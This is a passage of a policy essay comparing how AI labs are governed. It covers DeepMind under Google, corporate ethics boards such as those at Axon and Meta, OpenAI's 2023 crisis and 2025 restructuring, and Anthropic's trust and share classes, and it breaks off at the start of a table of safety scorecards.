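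That change could matter for safety whether or not the union wins. British law already protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime or a danger to health, and no contract can remove that protection. But a researcher who thinks the company is testing its models too quickly may have no crime to report, only a criticism of how managers do their job. A lifelong ban on criticism discourages researchers from giving such warnings.

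### Control and safety

Google made its biggest concessions when it was trying to buy DeepMind. Once it owned the lab, it was willing to discuss new boards and promise a great deal of money, but it never gave up the final say. Google would not part with a lab that its own products had come to depend on, though it did not oppose separate companies in general. Alphabet has let Isomorphic Labs seek outside investors, and Google is a founding investor in Dean's new company, a public benefit corporation.

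The founders of another lab could reasonably conclude that they should settle who will control the lab before they sell, while the buyer still needs their consent. They would also benefit from giving an outsider the right to enforce the terms, which DeepMind's review agreement does not seem to have done. But this is only one company's history, and a buyer with less need of DeepMind's technology might have let it become independent.

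Google's refusal is much weaker evidence about safety, because an independent DeepMind has never existed to compare with the one Google kept. An independent lab with $15 billion and a ban on weapons work in its constitution might have refused to work with the Pentagon. It might also have run short of money by 2023 and rushed to release a chatbot to attract investors.

An alternative is to compare DeepMind's conduct before and after it lost autonomy, but the largest loss, its merger with Google Brain in April 2023, came five months after ChatGPT appeared. If DeepMind spent less time testing its models after the merger, either closer control by Google or competition from OpenAI could explain the change. Not every change after the merger weakened the lab's commitments. In May 2024, DeepMind published its first framework for handling severe risks from its models.

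The ban on military use is the only condition of the 2014 sale that outsiders can track through to 2026. It did not stop Google from offering the armed forces a model that DeepMind helped build. An independent DeepMind might have kept the ban longer, though OpenAI's Pentagon contract makes that uncertain.

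## Ethics boards and review panels that were closed

DeepMind's staff are asking Google for an independent ethics body rather than a separate company. Google could agree to this and keep full ownership of DeepMind. If the body's outside members could permanently block a dangerous project, they would provide much of what supporters of separation want. Google would still fund DeepMind and pay for any harm DeepMind caused.

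Three companies have tried weaker versions of separation. DeepMind's health unit had a review panel from 2016 to 2018. Google announced an advisory council in 2019 and closed it about a week later. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, lost most of its AI ethics board in 2022. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, has more power than these bodies had and is still running.

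*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces when it creates one, such as who appoints the members, who pays them, what information they can see and whether the company must obey them. Some of these choices conflict. A board that is a separate legal entity can sign a contract that binds the company, but it relies on the company for most of its information. An internal committee of employees gets much more information, but managers can disband it at any time.

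### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind Health built Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. The app needed hospital records, and many people did not want a Google company to hold them. In response, Mustafa Suleyman chose nine outsiders in 2016 to review the unit's work. He had not worked with any of them before, and said he wanted people who would "yell at us." They elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as their chair.

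The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had unusual freedom, according to its first annual report (2017). Members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak to the press whenever they wished. They were unpaid, but DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without asking DeepMind. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, about a fifth of what DeepMind spent on an average employee in 2017, and DeepMind covered the amount over budget.

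The panel hired a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the locks on the data centre, and published the results in full, including some minor failings. Huppert writes in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that he asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow the same examination, and that it replied it did not need to because it knew its software was secure.

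The panel also commissioned lawyers to judge whether DeepMind had broken the law in its work with the Royal Free Hospital in London. The lawyers concluded that it had not, because it had processed the records on the hospital's behalf. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator, took the same view of DeepMind's role and found that the hospital had broken data protection law.

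The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel could not block anything, but DeepMind acted on many of its recommendations. According to the panel's second report (2018), the unit dealt with the security failings, published its newer contracts with hospitals and removed a yes-or-no button in Streams that clinicians might have misunderstood. It also did far more to consult patients. But the panel complained for the second year running that DeepMind had not properly explained its relationship with Google.

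The panel's terms also changed in 2018. Members would receive £6,157 a year and would give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. DeepMind's head of applied AI, a post Suleyman held, would have the final say on new members. These restrictions were modest, but they let a manager whose work the panel reviewed decide who joined it.

Five months after that report, Google took over Streams and the panel ended. DeepMind said the panel was too focused on Britain and "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. Huppert writes that neither Google Health nor the research group that stayed in DeepMind has used an equivalent approach.

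The reviewers had worried about the right thing, but they had little chance of foreseeing the takeover. Huppert explains that nobody could tell them about plans at the Alphabet level because they had signed no confidentiality agreements. This left them free to publish but without information about plans at the parent company, where the decision that ended their work was made. Financial auditors handle a similar difficulty by reading confidential papers but publishing only their opinion. A future panel could do the same, provided that the company could not edit the opinion.

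Mallaby takes a less favourable view of the panel in his biography of Hassabis. He thinks the outsiders served their own reputations, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin agrees. This is plausible, since the members were prominent and at first unpaid, and a public figure can gain from criticising Google. They may also have lacked the time or knowledge to do the job well. Quartz reported in 2017 that they did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data.

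However, reviewers who mainly wanted attention would have got more of it by condemning DeepMind over the hospital records than by publishing a legal opinion clearing it. Reviewers who care about their reputations can also have a reason to be honest, because they would share the blame for a scandal they overlooked. Brin was a founder of the parent company, so he was not a neutral judge of people appointed to criticise part of it.

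Huppert isn't neutral either, but his claim is fairly modest. He calls the panel's record "a mixed bag", saying that it improved how the unit worked but did not persuade the public to trust the unit, partly because journalists were used to sanitised reports and treated each criticism as a hint of something worse. The changes to Streams and to the contracts support his account. Even if Mallaby and Brin are right about the members' motives, the panel closed because the unit it reviewed no longer existed.

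### Google's week-long council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council was too short-lived to test anything except how Google chose its members. In March 2019, Google appointed eight people to advise it on the ethics of its AI work. They were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions, but would have had no power to block a project. It is unclear whether Google meant to pay them or how much of its work it would have shown them.

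Employees petitioned Google to reverse two controversial appointments to its council. Much of the anger was about Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her position on transgender rights. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy, publicly resigned. Google then closed the council before it had met.

Schuett and colleagues conclude that a company should have a committee with enough time and expertise choose an ethics board's first members. That might have saved Google's council, but it would not have given the members any authority. Google's employees had no formal role in the matter, yet they influenced the company more than its ethics advisers did.

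### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon's AI Ethics Board lasted about four years, and its members saw products that the company was still considering. Axon chose the members in 2018 from fields such as computer science, policing and civil liberties. It paid each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, so a member who attended both regular meetings in a year received $15,000. Members could publish their findings, but the board wrote in its first report that its purpose was to advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products."

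At first Axon often took its ethics board's advice. In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras, especially across different races and genders. Axon agreed not to develop it, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* reports that the company later accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations on Fleet 3, one of its products for police. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

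These were real changes, but it is hard to know how much Axon gave up by making them. A company loses little by agreeing not to sell face recognition that doesn't yet work well, and Axon made that promise only for the technology as it then stood. The drone was a harder test because Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, badly wanted it.

In the spring of 2022 the board considered a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser. Police would have used it only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. Members voted 8–4 against the trial. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also described the controls the trial would need and started work on a public report.

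On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and connect them to cameras that AI would monitor constantly. Axon's AI ethics board had warned against such surveillance for years. Its members pleaded with the company not to make the announcement, but Axon went ahead without the consultation it had promised them. Nine of them resigned four days later, as they explain in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

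Axon then paused work on the drone, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). Smith said it was unfortunate that the members had left before the company could address their questions. Barry Friedman, one of the nine, said Smith's call for public dialogue "was really just jumping over the head of the board," according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

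The resignations seem to have achieved what the vote could not. But a board can resign only once, and it then loses access to the company's plans. Axon replaced the board with an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products. Reilly reported in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that Axon later bought a maker of military drones. The purchase does not prove that Axon revived the Taser drone, but the nine people who had objected most strongly were no longer there to ask whether it had.

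### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, gave its Oversight Board two protections that the other bodies lacked. First, the board has a separate source of money. Meta pays into a trust and cannot take the money back, and the trust owns the company that employs the board's staff. Second, the board now takes the lead in selecting new members, although Facebook picked a few initial members, who helped choose others. The separation is incomplete because Meta appoints the trustees.

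The other protection is the board's power to make binding decisions about individual posts. Five members hear a case and have up to 90 days to decide it. Fortune (2021) explained that Facebook had seven days to carry out a ruling unless doing so would break the law. In a recent case, the board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake video of a British politician that Meta had decided to leave up. Schuett and colleagues know of no other ethics board whose decisions bind the company. They add that even a binding decision rests on a contract, so a company that ignored one would at worst face a claim for breach of contract.

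The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, and Meta has to respond but doesn't have to agree. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, the board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and Meta implemented about 75% of them. That is a respectable share, but it gives a clearer sentence in a rulebook the same weight as an expensive change to how the platforms work.

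Election policy is one area where Meta has resisted the Oversight Board. After problems during Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked the company to publish measures of how well its election safeguards worked. The Oversight Board (2026) complained in October that Meta still had not done so four years later. By then Meta had wrongly removed an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during another election.

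Meta's power over the board's future also became clearer in April 2026, when Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding that year and told members it might stop paying after 2028. Staff were expecting layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases. One option was for the trust to set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

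The two sides reached an agreement in May. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, the board's co-chair, announced that Meta had secured the board's operations through 2028. MediaPost, citing Reuters, put the new money at $13 million. Schuett and colleagues gave the board's annual budget in earlier years as $20 million, so the new money alone would have covered about eight months. An irrevocable trust protects money that a company has already paid but does not make the company pay more. The co-chairs' criticism in October suggests that the negotiations had not made them timid.

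### The powers they lacked

The table compares the four bodies using criteria from Schuett and colleagues.

| | DeepMind Health panel | Google's council | Axon's board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | Suleyman | Google | Axon | Facebook at first, now mainly the board itself |
| Members' pay | None, then £6,157 a year | Unclear | $5,000 a year plus $5,000 a meeting | Six figures, reportedly |
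| Source of funds | DeepMind, year by year | Google | Axon | Trust that Meta pays into |
| What they could see | Nearly everything in the unit, but not Alphabet's plans | Nothing before it closed | Planned products, but Axon could bypass them | Evidence in each case, and Meta's answers |
| Could they publish? | Yes | A summary, as planned | Yes | Yes |
| Could they block anything? | No | No | No | Yes, but only decisions on posts |
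| Outcome | Ended when Google took over the unit, 2018 | Closed after about a week, 2019 | Nine members resigned, 2022 | Active, with funding through 2028 |

None of these bodies could stop a product launch, which is when a safety commitment is most likely to cost a company money. OpenAI has since given that power to a safety committee, though its members are OpenAI's own directors. DeepMind's proposed nine-member board would have had more power than any of the four, because its outside members would have voted on how the company was run.

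The closed bodies also had no enforceable right to hear about a decision in advance. Axon had promised to consult its board, but the board's rules imposed no penalty when it broke that promise. A contract could penalize a company for launching a product without a review, but the penalty would have to be large. If an early release is worth $2 billion, as in the earlier example, a company would pay $10 million to skip the review.

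The arrangement was also weak because the companies could end it or let it lapse. DeepMind's panel had an annual budget and a remit tied to one unit, so it did not survive a reorganisation. A board with several years' funding held in trust, and a contract that passed to whoever took over the unit, might have continued to oversee Streams after it moved to Google. The members would also need protection from dismissal. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company never be able to remove members because of the substance of their decisions.

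The three bodies that closed were therefore too weak to show whether an outside board can replace structural separation. Google's council never started work. The experience of the other two suggests that advice and publicity can improve a product but cannot stop a plan that the company's leaders are determined to pursue.

Meta's Oversight Board is the closest to a real test of whether a company will obey outsiders. It has had the final say on some of Meta's decisions for about six years, which shows that a large company can sustain such an arrangement. But restoring or removing a single post costs Meta almost nothing, and the board has no authority over the release of Meta's AI models. Nobody knows whether a company would obey such a board if a ruling cost it billions.

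Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a board with that much power, because it would limit their own. As an alternative, they suggest letting an ethics board appoint some of the company's directors. That would give outsiders influence over every decision the directors make, including decisions about releases. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust a similar power. However, a parent that owned all of a lab's shares could usually undo such an arrangement.

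## OpenAI and Anthropic: charters outside a parent company

OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company that could take away their directors' powers, as a parent can with the board of an in-house lab. But both labs need a lot of money and computing power, much of it from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Their legal independence matters most when the directors want something that investors, suppliers or staff oppose, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

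### OpenAI's charity and its main supplier

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business. Investors in the business accepted a cap on their returns and could not appoint a director. The charity's board could hire and dismiss the chief executive, and OpenAI stated in its 2018 charter that its primary duty was to humanity.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It did not get a board seat, but it got an exclusive contract to supply OpenAI's computing power and a licence to put OpenAI's models into its own products. OpenAI therefore could not easily train its next model without Microsoft, which could have kept selling the existing models even if OpenAI had collapsed.

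The board did have strong leverage in one respect, because Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI and the board decided when OpenAI had built it. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe leaked documents in which the two companies agreed that OpenAI's technology would have to generate $100 billion in profit to count as AGI. Fletcher and Khan argue that such a threshold may reward delay, or vagueness about what a model can do, because declaring AGI changes what each company is entitled to even if the technology stays the same. DeepMind's 2014 agreement with Google, which also applied only to AGI, had a similar weakness.

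### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chairman and resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

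The directors were entitled to do this, and no court stopped them. Over the weekend investors and executives pressed them to bring Altman back, but the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI lab, and said their colleagues could join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. By Tuesday night the board had agreed to Altman's return.

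Microsoft offered OpenAI's staff the same computing power elsewhere, which removed most of the disadvantage of leaving. It did not need to threaten OpenAI's own supply. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said of OpenAI that November that his company was "below them, above them, around them."

Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That was a fair reading of the charter, since a charity that exists to benefit humanity has no duty to preserve a particular business. But after a collapse, most of the same people would have continued the work inside Microsoft, with no charity overseeing them. Even a director who distrusted Altman could reasonably have preferred to keep him at OpenAI under a weakened board.

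The old directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman accepted an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The investigation finished in March 2024, and Altman rejoined the board that month. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. OpenAI did not publish the full findings, so outsiders cannot check them.

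The directors also gave the staff almost no explanation and had not found a permanent successor whom the staff would accept. A board that avoided these mistakes might have made the dismissal last, but it would still have faced employees with valuable shares and an outside company ready to hire them all.

### The bargain of 2025

Investors also used their money to change the structure. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had by then proposed to end the charity's control. After opposition from former staff, outside experts and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it agreed to keep the charity in charge, and completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

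The business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors 47%. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. In exchange, it gave up its claim to all profits above the old caps. Whether this was a good deal for the charity depends on how much money AGI would make. If the company is an ordinary success, 26% of it is probably worth more than any profits left after investors had reached their caps. If AGI captured as much of the economy as Altman once suggested it might, the charity gave up most of a very large sum.

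The Foundation kept the power to choose nearly all of the company's directors, and the attorneys general attached conditions to how those directors behave:

- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require changes to a model or halt its release.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.
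- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The committee's power to halt a release is unusually clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve AI companies' safety policies and found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

Critics doubt that the committee would use this power against the company. When the new structure began, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company the Foundation was meant to supervise. Directors who have approved a launch on one board are unlikely to overrule it on the other. Defenders can reply that the Foundation's directors have a legal duty to its mission whichever other board they sit on, and that two attorneys general can enforce that duty. This is a reasonable answer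 for an open breach, but an attorney general would find it much harder to show that a committee had accepted weak test results too readily.

Both companies gave up some power in the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing power, although OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. OpenAI's board lost its sole authority to decide when AGI had arrived, because a panel of independent experts now had to verify any such declaration. Even if the panel agreed, Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The board therefore lost its best threat against its largest investor, which was to cut Microsoft off from new models by declaring AGI.

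By late 2026 OpenAI was much less dependent on a single supplier. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts contracts for OpenAI's computing power worth up to $730 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Amazon supplies OpenAI too. A threat from Microsoft to stop supplying OpenAI would do less damage now than in 2023. But OpenAI has also taken on far larger bills, and the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are unpublished. Those terms may become public if OpenAI goes ahead with the stock market listing it has confidentially filed for.

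Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, has tried to enforce its original mission in court. Fletcher and Khan cite his argument that GPT-4 and two later models had already reached a form of AGI, which under the AGI clause would have put them outside Microsoft's licence. In March 2025 the judge declined to block the restructuring while the case continued, and called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a trust he could enforce. His suit has not removed the Foundation, which still controlled OpenAI in early December 2026.

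### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and then founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Amodei has denied that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He says that arguing with somebody else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to pursue your own with people you trust.

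That account gives some support to the view that structure is secondary. OpenAI had a charter, was controlled by a charity and had no parent company, but its head of research still thought that who ran the lab mattered more. Anthropic's founders nevertheless gave their own company an elaborate structure and kept a great deal of power within it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a status that defines which interests its directors must balance, whereas the OpenAI Foundation can replace OpenAI's directors if they balance interests badly. It is therefore hard to agree with Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), which calls Anthropic's status "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The Foundation's closer counterpart at Anthropic is the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

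The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Four seats were filled in October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

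Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance, "not an AI safety body." None of the four made their name in AI research, so they would depend on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous. But their main job is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may be good at that. They also built their reputations elsewhere, so they need Anthropic's approval less than an AI researcher hoping to work in the industry would.

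*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under Anthropic's listing papers, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Its influence comes from appointing directors and receiving advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic must tell the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or before a majority of the company's shares changes hands. The directors appointed by the trust could then try to stop the transaction.

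The trust has not always held a majority on the board. In April 2026 it filled the last of its four seats by appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, and loops found his seat still empty in early October. During those months the board had three directors appointed by the trust and three others, and the company's rules at the time let the chief executive break most ties. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by appointing someone. Although it is meant to act quickly in a crisis, it left its most important power unused for about five months.

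### The October filing

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders also had to guess at the trust's rules. Four days before Anthropic filed to go public, Bilanz complained in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, that the trust had enormous influence under undisclosed terms. loops had asked the company to publish the agreement. According to Rijo, Anthropic filed both the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus on 26 October. Going public therefore made the safeguards easier to examine, which private investment had not done.

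Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares, three of which exist only to give somebody votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, up to 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | General matters, 50.1% of the vote | No |
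| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the new votes were meant to help insulate them from shareholder pressure. If every public shareholder opposed the founders on a general matter, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%.

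A majority of the founders decides how to cast these votes. While all seven remain, four of them can therefore control more than half of the general vote. If only three remained, two would be enough. If no majority agrees, the votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a proposal that won 60% of the Class A votes would also get 60% of the founders' votes. The founders lose this share of the vote once the number of them still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

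Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $20 billion at the price Anthropic set for its offering, and has promised to give away 80% of them. The seven founders would then own roughly 2% of the company and still control 50.1% of the general vote. Owning so little of the company might make them more willing to accept a costly delay, since they would lose little of the profit. But each would still have about $4 billion in shares, which is enough to influence someone's judgement. Shareholders also have no way to remove the founders' votes if the founders abandon the mission.

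Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms after the founders leave and their special share is gone, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once widely used staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win more than one annual election to replace most of the board. If someone who did not share Anthropic's mission ever obtained the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but they would owe their seats to that person.

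The trust's powers do not expire, but others can change them. In 2023 Anthropic said a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the trust without its trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. An employee who joins a competitor loses the special voting shares, so researchers who left for another lab in protest could no longer vote with them.

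If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given legal force to an alliance like the one that brought Altman back. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign, while Anthropic's founders and staff could use their votes. Anthropic defends the possibility of change as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." This is a serious argument, because trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue a private cause, and nobody else could easily correct them. Requiring the employees' support also prevents the founders from acting alone. But staff and founders are likely to agree in the case that matters most, when the trustees want to stop something both groups have spent years building.

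### Suppliers who are also owners

Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each on 18 November, and existing holders sold another 24 million (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News, for roughly 6% of the company. Because these shares carry so little power, Anthropic raised the money without giving buyers much say.

Anthropic gave its suppliers no general vote either, but they have other kinds of influence. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, some of which depends on milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a blog post from the investment marketplace Augment. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic. They also sell it computing power, and customers buy its models through their clouds. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that some of the companies Anthropic pays also lend it money.

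Those payments are large and hard to avoid. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that besides the $110 billion it has promised Amazon, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, even for capacity it never uses. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. AIStockWire adds that it can end each contract if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. It can also drop any parts of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver.

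Anthropic's position is less precarious than it appears from these figures. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the listing, and the sale of new shares raised another $79 billion before fees. Together, these sums would cover about three-quarters of the minimum payments due to the three cloud providers over several years. Anthropic's revenue has also grown faster than its computing and infrastructure costs, which Zinner reports were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue a year later.

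The contracts still make it expensive to stop development. If Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon were spread evenly over ten years, it would owe $11 billion a year, even in a year when it had halted development because a model was dangerous. Anthropic could use the computers for safety research or to serve customers with older models. But the longer the halt lasted, the more its directors would worry about paying for computers that no longer produced enough revenue.

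Borrowing adds to this pressure. Rijo describes an agreement under which the chip company Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for renting chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. At that rate, $10 billion of notes would grow to $15.6 billion in five years. Notes that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a breach period carry 13% interest, and $10 billion of those would grow to $19 billion over the same time.

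Amazon and Google would have reasons not to use their position as suppliers to influence Anthropic, since they profit when its value rises. Augment cites a Fortune report that roughly half of both companies' recent AI profit gains came from revaluing their stakes in the lab. If one of them withheld promised capacity, it would damage its own investment, lose a very large customer to the other and perhaps free Anthropic from its minimum payments. Even if Anthropic could end the contract, however, it would still have to replace the missing chips, and few other suppliers could deliver enough of them quickly.

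Having several suppliers helps only if they don't all face the same pressure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the American government, which could pressure them all at once. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in 2026 came close to testing this, and in November Anthropic still had contracts with all three. That is encouraging evidence of independence, although as far as is known, the government did not order them to stop supplying Anthropic.

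### Who holds which power

The two labs have spread control among different people.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the chief executive? | The company's board, nearly all of which the Foundation chooses | The board, where the trust elects four of seven directors |
| Who can change the charter? | The board and shareholders, with the Foundation choosing the board and the attorneys general getting notice of major changes | The board and the founders' company for most changes; founders and employees can overrule the trust, by Mowshowitz's reading |
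| Who can withhold computing power? | Mainly Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, on largely undisclosed terms | Mainly Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which would risk breaching their contracts |
| Who can sue over the mission? | Two attorneys general; shareholders with at least 2% | Shareholders with at least 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less |

On paper, OpenAI's Foundation could remove a chief executive more easily than Anthropic's trust could. The Foundation chooses nearly the whole board, so it can replace directors who refuse to act. At Anthropic, the founders' votes decide the three seats the trust does not fill. If those three directors supported the chief executive, Dario Amodei, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him, and with one of their seats empty they could not win. His sister, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board and sits on the committee that handles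 nominations. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board.

The trust may be more willing to act than the Foundation. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and do not include the chief executive, whereas Altman sits on the board of the Foundation, which supervises him. Neither body has yet tried to dismiss a chief executive under its present rules, so nobody knows whether the staff would force a reversal.

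Anthropic's charter would be harder for any one group to change. Under Delaware law, the board has to propose an amendment before shareholders vote on it, so the trust's four directors and the founders could each block a change the other wanted. This protects the existing safeguards but also makes them hard to improve. OpenAI's Foundation has more control over charter changes, so OpenAI's safeguards depend more on whether the Foundation's directors are really independent of the company.

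Outsiders can enforce OpenAI's commitments more easily than Anthropic's. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can act for the public without owning shares in OpenAI, and they have already made the company change its plans once, though they have many other duties and little expertise in AI. Anthropic is not a charity, and its trust has no such public supervisor. Morley and colleagues explain that the company itself can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. People whom a model might harm cannot enforce it.

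Anthropic's listing has made it much easier for shareholders to sue it for failing to balance its duties as a public benefit corporation. Delaware allows such a suit by shareholders who together own 2% of the company's shares, which would cost around $28 billion at Anthropic's offering price. Once a company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at that price. A group of worried researchers could afford that. The case would still be hard to win, because Delaware protects directors who made an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could have made. If OpenAI lists its shares, the same $2 million threshold will apply to its shareholders.

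## Have in-house or independent labs kept more of their safety commitments?

If separation protects safety, OpenAI and Anthropic should have better records than labs with a parent company. They have made more safety commitments than Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and outside assessors rate them higher. But labs of both kinds have weakened commitments that became hard to keep. In 2026, when the Pentagon demanded the right to use AI models for any lawful purpose, one of the two independent labs refused and the other signed.

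### Two scorecards

The newest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weigh the indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain grades, on the American scale from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

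Stelling and colleagues looked more narrowly at twelve companies' safety frameworks, the documents that describe how a company will handle severe risks. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it leaves out and 100% on one it meets in full. Saying that the company "may" do something scores lower than saying that it will.

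| Lab | Index, overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | 34% |
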